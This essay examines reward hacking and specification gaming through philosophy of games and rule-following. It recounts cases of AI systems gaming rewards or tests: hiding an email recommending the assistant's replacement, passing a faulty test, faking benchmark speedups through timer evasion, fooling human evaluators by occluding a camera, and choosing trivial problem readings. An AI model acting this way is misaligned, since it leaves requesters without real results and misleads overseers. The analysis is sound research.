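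Training tasks are often new, so no community has customs about them, and their rewards may show little about their purpose. For instance, the reward for cleaning only the attic didn't show whether the other rooms mattered, and only the owner could say.

The intention view also avoids an objection to interpretivism, that umpires who add to the rules claim a power nobody gave them. People who set a task already have the power to decide what it is. They could hardly write all of it down, though. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* uses prompts that instruct agents to follow the rules of a text game but don't specify what they may do with the computer files around it. If an objective contained only what its author wrote, agents would be allowed to do anything the author hadn't mentioned.

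### Teaching the children to gamble

In a boxed remark beside section 70 of the *Investigations*, someone asks Wittgenstein to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the person who asked says, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether that person must have thought of excluding dice when giving the order, and he clearly expects the answer no. The complaint is still fair, even though few people think about gambling when they ask somebody to entertain children.

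Wittgenstein makes the same point about arithmetic. A teacher orders a pupil to keep adding two, and the pupil does so correctly up to 1000 but continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012. The teacher can truthfully say "I meant you to write 1002", without having thought of that step beforehand. But if meaning something does not require thinking of it, Wittgenstein asks, how can we judge what somebody meant? There are at least three things that "the author intended to exclude this" could mean:

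- **A thought:** the exclusion crossed the author's mind.
- **A disposition:** the author would have objected if someone had asked at the time.
- **A reflective judgement:** the author would object after seeing the result, understanding how it came about and considering what the task was for.

Wittgenstein rejects the first as an account of meaning and suggests something like the second. When the teacher claims to have known that 1002 came next, the claim means roughly that the teacher would have answered "1002" if asked. Wittgenstein compares it to saying that one would have jumped in if somebody had fallen into the water.

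An exploit from the video game StarCraft II can test all three. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a separate agent controls each unit in a small army, and the agents must learn to fight together. The researcher Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without extra rewards for intermediate steps, the reward kept rising and the team thought training was going well. When they looked at what the agents were doing, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. The team later changed the boundary to prevent this.

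Nobody on the team seems to have thought of this tactic beforehand, so the intention to exclude it cannot have been a thought about the tactic. The same is true of every unforeseen exploit. One could reply that the designers did have the relevant thought that the agents should learn to control army units. But the agents were controlling their units when they marched them off the field, so something besides that thought has to determine that the designers did not mean this kind of control.

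The dispositional sense does better. If a colleague had asked whether the agents could win by handing their armies to the built-in AI, the team would presumably have said no, since they wanted to train the agents to fight. This was true before the agents found the exploit, so the designers did not invent the objection afterwards. But the answer depends on which question the colleague asks. If the colleague had asked whether units could go anywhere on the map, the team might have said yes.

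On reflection, the team also objected to the behaviour, which Foerster called "not ideal for the task we had in mind". But they might have been satisfied if they had only wanted a program that won battles, since the game already included one.

### Walking without feet

A designer's dispositions and reflective judgements can differ when the designer is wrong about what is possible. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Batra and colleagues (2024) with a simulated humanoid robot. Such simulators usually restart a trial when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. The team removed this limit to see what gaits their algorithm would find. The algorithm searched for gaits with every possible proportion of foot contact, from feet that never left the ground to feet that never touched it. The team thought the second extreme made no sense. But the robot fell over immediately and learned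 to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and hardly using its feet.

If asked beforehand whether a robot on the floor could count as walking, the team might well have said no. But they wanted as many gaits as possible, so on reflection they had good reason to accept this one, whereas a team designing a robot to walk around a hospital would have had good reason to reject it.

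Reflection seems the best of the three senses, because it corrects for what the author did not know. It is also the hardest to find out, and an author who reflects may be making a new decision instead of reporting an old intention. Wittgenstein considers someone who explains which of two things he meant. He asks whether the person is observing a connection or making one, and suggests that one can say both.

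The order to add two leaves little room for a new decision, because anyone who has learned arithmetic will write 1002. The order to show the children a game is less definite. Until someone asks, the speaker may not know whether they would object to Snakes and Ladders, which uses dice, or to poker played for matchsticks. They may also answer differently after seeing how much the children enjoy the game. If any later answer counts as what the speaker meant all along, the task starts to resemble Hart's game of scorer's discretion, because the person doing it can only try to predict what the speaker will say.

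### Licking the paint

In 1946 William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that critics should not use an artist's intentions to judge whether a work succeeds. Many literary critics now go further and deny that the author's intention determines what a work means. They call relying on it the intentional fallacy. The games scholar Olli Tapio Leino thinks other scholars commit this fallacy when they insist on playing a game as its designer intended.

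Nguyen, in *The right way to play a game*, replies that a game's rules and goals are prescriptions that determine what the work is, not what it means. Someone who licks the paint of Van Gogh's *Irises* with closed eyes has encountered the canvas but not the painting, and someone who reads the words of *The Brothers Karamazov* in random order has not read the novel. The prescriptions to look at the painting and to read the words in order don't tell people what to think of the work. Similarly, a game consists of some software or cardboard together with prescriptions such as following the rules and trying to win. The same material can belong to different works. An artist could present an old Space Invaders cabinet as a sculpture to walk around, a game to play or a place for people to gather and chat.

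These prescriptions apply only to people who want to experience that particular work. Speedrunners who use glitches to get through Super Mario World do nothing wrong, but Nguyen considers speedrunning a different game made from the same software. If a friend had recommended Super Mario World, speedrunning it would not be following the friend's advice.

This agrees with the intention view that designers have authority over what the activity is. The StarCraft team could say that agents that left the field were no longer doing the task, even though they were using the same simulator. But Nguyen gives private intentions much less authority. Following the philosopher Sherri Irvin, he holds that artists set prescriptions through public acts, such as selling a book in a bookshop instead of putting it behind glass in a museum, or announcing how people should approach the work.

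When designers have not stated their intentions, Nguyen looks for the best explanation of a game's prominent features. The board game 1830, about railway companies and their shares, has a rule for shares whose price has fallen far enough. The rule makes sense only to players who know how to push a price down on purpose, so he infers that people must play 1830 several times to encounter it properly. This is close to Simon's method for sport. It does not require access to the designer's mind, and a wish that the designer neither expressed nor built into the game would have no authority.

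Prescriptions also cover only part of what a designer may want. In the railway game 1830, a player can set up a company with a hidden flaw, persuade others to invest and then loot it. The looter would still be playing 1830 even if the designer had privately hoped for honest railway building. Nguyen's account therefore leaves players free to win in ways the designer never imagined or would dislike.

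This is difficult to apply to trained agents, because public acts inform only an audience that can understand them. The StarCraft team could describe their benchmark to other researchers as a test of coordination, but the agents could learn only from the simulator and its rewards, so if they failed to play the game the designers intended, it was partly because no one had told them what that game was.

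### Surprises the designer is glad of

If reward hacking means obtaining reward in an unintended way, Move 37 seems to qualify, because nobody at DeepMind had planned it. The play of Libratus, a program that beat champion poker players in 2017, also seems to qualify. According to Dharna and colleagues, it made aggressive "overbets", which were not part of top-level poker at the time. Its designers wanted it to win and had no reason to object to a new way of winning.

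We can repair the definition by distinguishing between not intending something and intending that it not happen. The designers of Libratus may not have had any intention about overbets, but overbets helped it do what they did intend. When the StarCraft agents left the field, however, they defeated the purpose of training them to fight. So gaming should include only behavior that goes against an intention.

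This is a clear improvement, but it requires separating a designer's limits from mere expectations. Krenn gladly gave up the assumption about dimensions, whereas the tokamak physicists still objected to the coils after seeing that the strategy worked. Both assumptions were unstated, and a designer asked about either in advance might have defended it, so we can tell which was a limit only from the designer's judgement on reflection.

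### The email about a better assistant

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use a definition that refers to what "a model's developers or users" intend, which works well when the two want the same thing. In one of their settings, a model works as an email assistant and decides which messages the user should read. One message, from a colleague, recommends replacing the assistant with a better one. The researchers measure whether the model hides this message more often than a similar one about replacing the user's assistant for Slack, a workplace chat program.

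The user would presumably want to see the message, but a company that sells email assistants might prefer to hide it. If the company had trained the model to hide such messages, the developers would have intended the behaviour but the user would not have. The phrase "developers or users" does not make clear whether this would be gaming.

A coding task from the same study raises a similar problem. The model must write a program that passes a set of automatic tests, but one test expects a wrong answer. The default instructions allow the model to give up without submitting anything. The researchers count it as gaming if the model submits code that passes every test, including the faulty one. That is reasonable if the user wants a correct program. But if the user only wants to get some code past an employer's checks by the evening, then the user intends the model to pass the faulty test, although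 the employer would object.

One could say that gaming is always relative to somebody's objective, so the model could game the employer's objective while doing what the user asked. This is accurate, but it means that the designer's intention cannot decide every case, because people must first agree on whose intention counts.

### The flying wedge

Even a single author's intentions can conflict. The organisers of the Caribbean Cup wanted a winner in every match and presumably also wanted teams to attack their opponents' goal, but their golden-goal rule made these aims conflict. Knowing what the organisers intended does not tell us which aim they should have given up.

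People may also have no relevant intention until something threatens what they value. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, give the example of the "flying wedge" in American football, in which a team linked arms in a V shape in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule prohibited this, and it was very effective, but it was dangerous and made the game a dull contest of strength. The rule-makers later banned it. Badea and Artus suggest that people may not have realised how much they valued skill and artistry until the wedge left little room for them. If so, asking the rule-makers beforehand might not have revealed an objection.

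Badea and Artus use the wedge to illustrate what they call the interpretation problem. They claim that people or machines can interpret any rule in an unlimited number of ways, including some that are "not incorrect" but that its author would disapprove of. Their main example is Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that tries to collect as many paperclips as possible. It might steal them, and if its programmers prohibited stealing, it might make them out of something its owners needed. Each new prohibition is another rule that the machine has to interpret. Badea and Artus trace the problem to Wittgenstein, who in their reading showed that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application.

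In a debate with Hart, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller made the related claim that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without understanding its purpose. As Schauer (2008) explains, Hart thought that the words of a rule have a core of clear cases, and Fuller replied with the example of a truck used as a memorial.

Badea and Artus overestimate how well games illustrate the interpretation problem, because they treat new tactics as new interpretations of the rules. They point out that nobody could have deduced the Sicilian Defence, a chess opening, from the game's rules. But whoever invented it interpreted those rules the same way as everyone else. Similarly, people could agree that the rules allowed the flying wedge and still dislike it.

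The pupil who writes 1004 after 1000, by contrast, has misunderstood the order, and his answer is wrong. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) emphasises that Wittgenstein was not trying to show that rules are useless or that correctness is impossible. People learn to follow a rule through training and correction within a shared practice. Training can therefore rule out many misreadings, but a player who understands the rules perfectly may still find a tactic that the designer would hate.

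Adding more rules will not fully solve either problem. Badea and Artus propose giving machines values to guide how they interpret rules, including "relational" values such as being trusted by a particular person. That person's opinion would then determine how well the machine had succeeded, so the machine would not need a complete definition of trustworthiness.

This makes the author's reactions part of the objective, but a machine can learn to produce the reaction without doing what the author wants. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched pairs of video clips and chose the one where a robot claw seemed closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to position itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object, and the evaluators preferred those clips.

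## Which tasks resemble games and which are ordinary work

Philosophers developed these four accounts for games, where the goal is usually worth little apart from the rules that make it hard to reach. Much of what people ask of each other and of AI agents is ordinary work. Someone who asks a plumber to stop a leak does not want to keep the job difficult. One could therefore object that an account of games does not apply to tasks, but whether this is right depends on why the person wants the objective met.

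### One request, five purposes

Suppose a programmer, Maya, has a faulty program that fails a set of automated tests. She gives the program and the tests to a person or a coding agent and says, "Make these tests pass." She could have at least five reasons for asking.

She may want only the result. Usually this is a working program, and the tests are her evidence that it works. She has put no limit on the means, so any route to a working program is welcome, including copying somebody else's fix. Editing the tests so that they always pass is useless to her only because it leaves the program broken. In rarer cases she wants exactly what she said. If the tests belong to a feature that her company has dropped and are holding up a release, she may be happy for someone to edit them. Both cases are what Suits called technical activity.

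Someone who wants a program fixed may also want the fix to respect limits from outside the task. If the program handles hospital records, nobody may send those records to another company to find the fault, or copy code whose licence forbids commercial use. These limits protect patients and the hospital's legal position, so an unusual solution is still welcome if it endangers neither.

Maya may be testing a job candidate's ability. Suppose she already has a repaired copy of the program and will delete the candidate's version after the interview. She wants evidence about the candidate, so she has to exclude any shortcut that would let someone without the ability pass. Copying a fix is therefore cheating here, though it was perhaps the best method when she wanted a working program.

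If she is training somebody, she excludes shortcuts that let the trainee skip the practice. These overlap with the shortcuts that spoil a test, but a hint from Maya that would spoil the interview might be the most useful part of a lesson. A trainee who already knows the fault could pass the test honestly but learn nothing.

Finally, she may want the activity itself. Perhaps she and her friends meet on Fridays to repair broken programs for fun and have agreed not to look anything up. They accept that rule only because it makes the activity possible, which is what Suits calls the lusory attitude. Any workaround would defeat their purpose, even if it harmed nobody.

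| Why Maya wants the tests to pass | Editing the tests | Copying somebody's fix | Swapping in a ready-made library |
|---|---|---|---|
| To have a working program | Fails | Welcome | Welcome |
| To have one within outside limits | Fails | Welcome if the limits allow it | Welcome if the limits allow it |
| To test ability | Cheating | Cheating | Depends on the ability |
| To train somebody | Fails | Fails, unless the trainee studies the fix | Depends on the skill |
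| To enjoy the puzzle | Defeats the purpose | Defeats the purpose | Defeats the purpose, unless the players allow it |

Methods for measuring gaming tend to assume one of these purposes. In *SpecBench* (2026), a coding agent improves a program step by step against a public score, while a private score stands for the real task. A change counts as reward hacking if it raises the public score without raising the private one. This suits a requester who wants working code, but it would not catch the job candidate who copies a fix, because a copied fix that works raises both scores.

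### Exams as games

Only the Friday puzzle is a game in the full sense, but tests of ability come close. Reiland accepts that a closed-book exam is a game. The teacher already has the answers and doesn't need another copy, much as a golfer has no use for a ball in a hole. Correct answers are worth having only when students produce them under restrictions.

The restrictions in an exam, unlike those in a game, serve a purpose outside the activity. Teachers forbid notes because notes would hide what the students know, and they can use that purpose to judge shortcuts they did not foresee. A student who finds a three-line proof where the teacher expected a page has shown more ability than the exam required, but reading the answers in a window's reflection shows none, even if no rule forbids it.

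Russell's principle for umpires therefore applies to exams almost unchanged. A teacher can name the skills the exam tests and ask whether the shortcut displays or bypasses them. That question doesn't apply when Maya just needs a working program. A library that spares the programmer every difficulty is a good repair, because Maya was not testing anyone's ability to do without it. In such work, the dispute over implicit intent is mostly about which result the requester wanted and what it must not damage.

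### Playing to win and playing to struggle

The person who carries out a request may have a different purpose from the person who made it. In *Games*, Nguyen distinguishes the goal a player aims at during a game, such as scoring the most points, from the player's purpose, which is their reason for playing at all. Someone who proposes charades at a party tries to win, but their purpose is for everyone to have fun. If they compete so fiercely that the other guests are miserable, they may win and still fail in their purpose.

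Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of play. In achievement play, people play because they value winning, or something that follows from it, such as prize money. In striving play, they take on a temporary interest in winning for the sake of the struggle. One person can do both, such as by playing poker for the money and for the enjoyment.

Nguyen gives two arguments that striving play exists. In one, he describes taking up racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment, and imagines that they are evenly matched and that a professional offers free lessons to him alone. An achievement player should accept, but Nguyen could quite reasonably refuse, because the lessons would make the matches one-sided and spoil them.

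The other argument concerns what he calls stupid games, which are fun only if people try to win but are most fun when they fail. In Bag On Your Head, the players put paper bags over their heads and stumble about trying to pull off each other's bags. Anyone whose bag comes off is out. The best part comes when the last player, who has won without knowing it, gropes around an empty floor while the others try not to laugh. A player who cared only about winning would have no reason to enjoy this.

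In the racquetball case, the rules do not forbid lessons, so an adviser told only to maximize Nguyen's wins would book them. Nguyen would then win more without breaking any rule, but he would lose his reason for playing. So when people want an activity for its own sake, their purpose can exclude means that its rules permit.

Striving play can also serve a purpose outside the game. Nguyen counts a person who runs marathons for their health as a striving player, since the benefit comes from the running and not the result. Training fits this pattern, because a teacher who sets an exercise wants the student to make the effort of doing it and has little interest in the finished exercise.

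Achievement players who want what follows from winning are the most tempted to use an exploit. Nguyen remarks that marathon runners don't take taxis to the finish. Someone who wanted only the prize money would have a reason to take one if nobody was watching, but a striving player who took one would miss the point of the run. A program trained only on reward isn't much like either runner. Its designers give it a goal, but the goal doesn't include their purpose in setting it unless they find a way to build that in. A guest who notices that the party has gone quiet can stop trying so hard at charades, but a reward formula that counts correct guesses gives a program no reason to do the same.

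### Game scores and institutional metrics

Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) applies this distinction to life outside games. The 99% Invisible podcast episode *The Score* retells the book's opening story. As a young philosopher, Nguyen came to assume that success meant climbing the profession's rankings, although nobody had told him to care about them. He grew so bored with what he was writing that he nearly quit.

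He calls this value capture. Henderson describes the process in *The games we want to be playing*. A person whose values are rich and subtle, or becoming so, enters a social setting that offers a simplified version of them, often as a number. The simplified version then takes over.

*The Score by C. Thi Nguyen*, a reader's notes on the book, reports its central question of why scoring systems give so much pleasure in games and cause so much misery in institutions. Part of the answer is that people can leave a game. Another part is that points in a game are the goal, while an institution's scores are meant to measure something else. Basketball players are trying to get points, and during the game the points don't stand for anything they could measure badly. A philosophy department's ranking is supposed to indicate good philosophy, but it can rise while the philosophy gets worse.

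A game's scoring can also be bad. Kretchmar criticizes scoring that lets teams stall until the clock runs out because it makes for dull play, but a team that stalls has still won. A department that climbs the rankings by publishing safe and tedious papers, however, has not produced better philosophy.

Scoring work does not make it a game. In *The Gamification of Games and Inhibited Play*, Egerton (2025) says that people gamify an activity when they add game-like features that change at least some participants' motives, while the activity remains the same kind of activity. His example is a fitness app that awards points and ranks its users. They may start exercising to keep their place on the leaderboard, but they are still exercising and can still get injured. Likewise, a cleaning robot's owner still wants a clean house, even though the robot's reward is a number.

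Value capture is also a problem for the view that the designer's intention decides whether something has gone wrong. In ordinary specification gaming, someone still wants the original outcome and can object when the number rises without it. After value capture, that person may want only the number. If a department head has come to care only about the ranking, an agent that raises it by publishing many worthless papers has done what the head intended. Anyone who thinks this result is wrong must appeal to what the ranking was originally for, or to somebody else's interests.

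### A counterexample by any route

Mathematicians often want a result and do not mind how anyone finds it. One example is the Jacobian conjecture, which a counterexample disproved in July 2026. It concerns maps that compute each coordinate of a new point as a polynomial in the old coordinates. According to the conjecture, such a map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, a quantity built from its partial derivatives, is the same nonzero number at every point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (x, y) to (x − y², y).

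On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day. According to the entry, Alpöge said that Akhil Mathew had prompted the question and that work by the AI system Claude Fable had led to the counterexample.

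No rule restricted how anyone could look for a counterexample. A map found by a lucky guess or years of blind search would still refute the conjecture, because people can check the map without knowing how it was found. So nobody had grounds to complain that the method was unexpected.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) observes that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which the counterexample leaves open. The counterexample is still not an exploit, because the conjecture covered every number of dimensions and people had understood all along that a failure in three would refute it.

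Some mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true. A correct proof that nobody could follow would disappoint them, even if it satisfied someone who only needed the answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows that AI can solve interesting open problems without help, and adds that the impact on mathematics will depend on human experts understanding the solutions.

### Problems that somebody wrote down wrongly

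Before a computer can check a proof, somebody has to translate the problem into a formal language such as Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 formal statements, calls a translation that does not capture the intended problem a misformalization. Its contributors have fixed 291 of these. Sometimes the translator made a mistake, and sometimes the original text was wrong. In other cases the text was accurate but left out something its readers would assume, such as that trivial cases are excluded.

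The mathematician Paul Erdős's problem 978 asked whether infinitely many values of a certain polynomial have no divisor that is a (k−2)th power. Attempts to formalize it showed that it needed extra conditions, including that no prime's (k−2)th power divides every value of the polynomial. If one did, the answer would obviously be no, and the problem would not be worth posing.

An AI system can solve the trivial version of such a problem without making a mathematical mistake. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026) ran Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a website listed as open. They graded 200 of its answers as definitely right or wrong. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 solved the problem Erdős meant. The other 50 relied on a reading that missed his intent and often made the solution trivial.

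A companion paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, says that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even if a human expert would see that nobody intended it. The paper compares this to specification gaming. But Feng and colleagues point out that nobody had told Aletheia about the website's definitions, and that most of the unintended readings came from ambiguous terms. Shared customs therefore matter even in a task with no limits on the means, because they settle what the request's words refer to.

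Erdős problem 124 is a less clear case than it first appears. In late November 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle proved it in Lean. In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), Thomas Bloom, who created the Erdős problems website, explained that Erdős had published two versions. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which was about as hard as a competition problem. Its proof did not appear to address the harder one, which came from a 1996 paper. Bloom thought Erdős might have had the harder version in mind both times and miswritten it later, but called this pure speculation.

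The Lean statement also contained an unintended extra assumption. An extra assumption can make a problem easier, so Aristotle could have exploited it, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that Aristotle's proof did not use it. The proof therefore answers a question that Erdős asked in print, though not the one he meant to ask if he miswrote it.

A proof that depends on a mistake in the statement is worth little to someone who wants the conjecture settled. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) makes this point about proofs of weakened formal statements, which a computer will accept as readily as any other proof. Such a proof breaks no rule of mathematics, but it fails in the same way as editing Maya's tests, because the check passes without the result it was meant to confirm.

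The same proof is a success if the purpose is different. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run automatic provers on their collection, and when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mainly find misformalizations. They want to find these faults, so a proof that exploits one is useful to them.

### Eighteen times faster

Code-speed benchmarks combine ordinary work with tests of ability. KernelBench has 250 tasks in which a model rewrites short programs for graphics processors to run faster. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on these tasks with speed as the reward, and the model found two very different kinds of shortcut.

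One task was to multiply a matrix B by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along its diagonal. The reference program built the whole diagonal matrix and did a full multiplication, so most of its work was multiplying by zero. The model's program multiplied each row of B by the matching number on the diagonal, which gave the same answer 64 times faster.

The other shortcut exploited the benchmark's timer. A graphics processor can run several queues of work, called streams, at the same time. The model learned to create extra streams so that its programs could do work the timer missed. It did this on 82 of the 250 tasks, and the reported speedup rose to 18 times, though the computation took as long as before. Li and colleagues call that figure "entirely artificial".

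Both shortcuts avoided something the benchmark's makers had assumed a program would do. The first avoided unnecessary multiplication, which nobody wanted for its own sake, while the second avoided the measurement. Someone who needs fast code would welcome the first shortcut and get nothing from the second, and someone testing the ability to write fast code would also value only the first.

Other benchmarks have had similar trouble. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes programs that exploited repeated timing of the same calculation by saving the answer in the first round and returning it in later ones. The benchmark now moves the data by 256 bytes every round to stop programs from recognising a repeated input by its memory address.

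### Whether a loophole matters in a test

Krakovna and colleagues argue that loopholes are sometimes harmless. They say that researchers developing learning algorithms want to build agents that achieve whatever objective they are given. When Atari video games are used as a benchmark, for example, it doesn't matter whether an agent solves the task through a loophole. Finding one is even a good sign, because it shows that the algorithm can discover new ways of reaching an objective. Exploiting loopholes becomes a problem when people want the intended outcome in the world, such as a stack of bricks.

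The timer trick supports part of this. The training method can clearly find ways to raise a reward, since it found, from the scores alone, a weakness that the benchmark's makers had missed.

But Krakovna and colleagues also say that the Atari benchmark is for evaluating whether algorithms "can solve difficult tasks", and a loophole can undermine that evaluation. The tasks in KernelBench differ from one another, so a model that speeds up all of them honestly has to find many different improvements. The timer trick worked on 82 of the tasks, which replaced many hard tasks with one easier one, so repeated uses showed little that the first had not.

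Loopholes also distort comparisons between algorithms. Li and colleagues report an average speedup of 3.12 times for their finished system, and a median of 1.42. An algorithm that wrote equally good programs but never found the trick would have scored far below one with a reported speedup of 18, so researchers choosing between the two by score would have picked the one that was better at exploiting the timer.

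Makers of later benchmarks take loopholes seriously. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests code for a different kind of processor, says that its score is "only meaningful" if the outputs and running times come from the submitted program, and it counts defences against gaming as part of its specification. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) goes further and runs each program in a setting close to real use, because speed measured in isolation often tracks what matters in deployment but is not identical to it.

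The view of Krakovna and colleagues is therefore right for fewer kinds of tests than their example suggests. A loophole does no harm if researchers only want to know whether an algorithm can raise a number, but it does if they take the number as evidence of a particular skill, such as writing fast programs or playing a video game well. To judge whether a loophole does harm, one has to know what ability the task is meant to test, not just that it is a test.

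### Requests with several purposes

A sceptic may reply that real requests rarely have a single purpose. Li and colleagues used KernelBench to train and measure their model, and they also hoped to reduce demand for expensive processors. A teacher may set homework both to give students practice and to grade them.

A shortcut often defeats several of a task's purposes at once. The timer trick did not make the code faster, gave no evidence of programming skill, and taught the model the wrong lesson. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a student who copies another student's homework gets no practice and a misleading grade. In such cases, nobody has to decide which purpose comes first to rule out the shortcut.

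In other cases the purposes conflict. A hint helps a student practise but makes the grade less informative. The teacher then has to decide which matters more, or separate the two by setting homework for practice and an exam for the grade. Until then, a student who asks a friend for a hint serves one purpose at the expense of the other, so neither "gaming" nor "good work" fully describes what the student did.

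Implicit intent is harder still to identify when the requester has not settled on a purpose, or even on a question. The Erdős Problems website stated problem 728 vaguely. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), an AI system's first proof settled one version, but it was unclear whether Erdős had intended that version. He died in 1996, so nobody could ask him. Users of the website worked out what he had probably meant, and AI systems then produced a second proof. The mathematician Terence Tao described the result as solved "in the spirit of the problem", as that community had reconstructed it.

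It seems wrong to say that the first proof gamed the problem, because there was no agreed problem to game. It also seems wrong to say that the proof solved it. People later reconstructed the problem by asking which version would have been worth posing, much as an interpretivist asks what the rules of a sport are for. The reconstruction gave them a standard to apply to the second proof.

An agent that receives Maya's request can often satisfy her without knowing her purpose. Finding and repairing the fault without outside help or harm to anyone will satisfy her under all five purposes. Editing the tests will fail her whichever purpose she has, except in the unusual case where she wants only a passing result. But the agent would have to learn her purpose before copying somebody's fix, because copying is welcome if she needs a working program and cheating if she is running an interview.

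## Game scores and simulator bugs: the accounts tested on trained agents

Maya's computer permits edits to her tests, and the four accounts differ on whether this kind of permission makes a move part of the game. Sirlin would accept any move the program allows, while the other accounts set further limits based on customs, the point of the activity or what the designer wanted. Trained agents are a good test of these accounts because they find moves that nobody thought to forbid, and the researchers who built the tasks have often recorded their own reactions.

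Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward is flawed, and an agent can earn it without doing what the designers wanted. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment has a bug or lacks a restriction, so the agent can avoid the challenge. These categories appear to match two of Suits's elements. A flawed reward sets the wrong prelusory goal, and a flawed environment lacks a constitutive rule forbidding an easier way to reach the goal.

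### The boat in the lagoon

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most people take its goal to be finishing quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats, according to *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by the AI company OpenAI. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing, so they trained an agent on the score.

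The agent found a lagoon where it could drive in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps towards the real goal. OpenAI describes them as the game's own score, which lets a formalist say that the agent excelled at what the program itself counts.

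In Suits's terms, the prelusory goal of a race is to cross the finish line ahead of the others, and the reward replaced that goal with scoring points. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have circled forever on a track without a lagoon. But an agent rewarded only for points would finish such a track only if finishing happened to raise its score, so removing the lagoon would have hidden the wrong goal without correcting it.

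### The score and the amulet

In NetHack, a text-based game from 1987, the player goes down through about fifty dungeon levels, retrieves an amulet and returns to the surface. Players call this ascension. AI agents almost never ascend, so they would learn nothing from a reward for ascension alone. Researchers usually reward the in-game score instead, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper.

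Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 NetHack competition many high-scoring agents learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters there. The organisers attribute more of this behaviour to the agents' designers. In *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) describe the "intentional restriction" of agents to the top levels and complain that many teams used strategies that raised the score at the expense of progress. Programs with hand-written strategies took the top three places overall. The best entry in the neural-network category showed signs of staying on the first level. It used a trained network only for fighting and hand-written rules for exploring, so this behaviour probably came from its designers rather than its training.

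The teams were responding to how the organisers ranked entries, first by number of ascensions and then by median score. No entry came close to ascending, so median score determined the ranking. The organisers also made each entry play many kinds of character, including weak ones such as the tourist, so teams had a strong incentive to help their weaker characters. Staying near the top of the dungeon protected these characters from dangerous monsters, although many starved because they did not explore enough to find food.

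The winning entry's median score was 5,300 points, while human runs that end in ascension average 6.98 million. Hambro and colleagues chose score as the measure because it usually goes with good play, but they knew that some experts try to ascend with as few points as possible, so a high score is clearly not those players' goal.

Researchers still train agents on game scores. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), agents earn reward for every increase in the score, but the evaluation adds a separate measure of progress because the score does not always track progress towards winning.

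### Meeting the Oracle on the first level

Dharna and colleagues recount a second NetHack case, a 2024 experiment by Martin Klissarov and colleagues. The researchers trained an agent with a reward based on a language model's judgements of what looks like progress in NetHack. They tested the agent on finding the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier methods had often failed at this, but the new agent succeeded 40% of the time.

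The researchers found that the agent never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mould, killed it and ate it. In NetHack this makes the character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance at random. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle. The success check used only the symbol on the screen, so it recorded that the agent had arrived.

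Hallucination is a normal part of NetHack, so this was not a bug in the game. The check was at fault because it accepted anything that looked like the Oracle. This goal was also wrong, though much closer to the right one than the boat's score was. Earlier algorithms never found the trick, and Klissarov and colleagues suspected that theirs did because it explored more deeply. A goal's description can therefore seem adequate until an agent is good enough to find where the description differs from what was intended.

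### Surfing on boxes

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each time step, the hiders earn 1 if the seekers can see none of them and lose 1 if any are visible. The seekers' rewards are the reverse. The hiders prepare during the first 40% of each game, when the seekers cannot move and neither team earns rewards.

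After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump in. After 10 million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them. The researchers thought this would be the last development. But by 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, and a box moved with the agent gripping it. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

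According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders had also exploited an earlier version of the arena. It had no edges, so they picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The designers then enclosed the arena, and Baker and colleagues describe a penalty of 10 for agents that go too far outside it.

Running away forever fits the idea of a missing constitutive rule. The hiders stayed out of sight, which was their goal, but children playing hide-and-seek usually agree beforehand on how far they may go.

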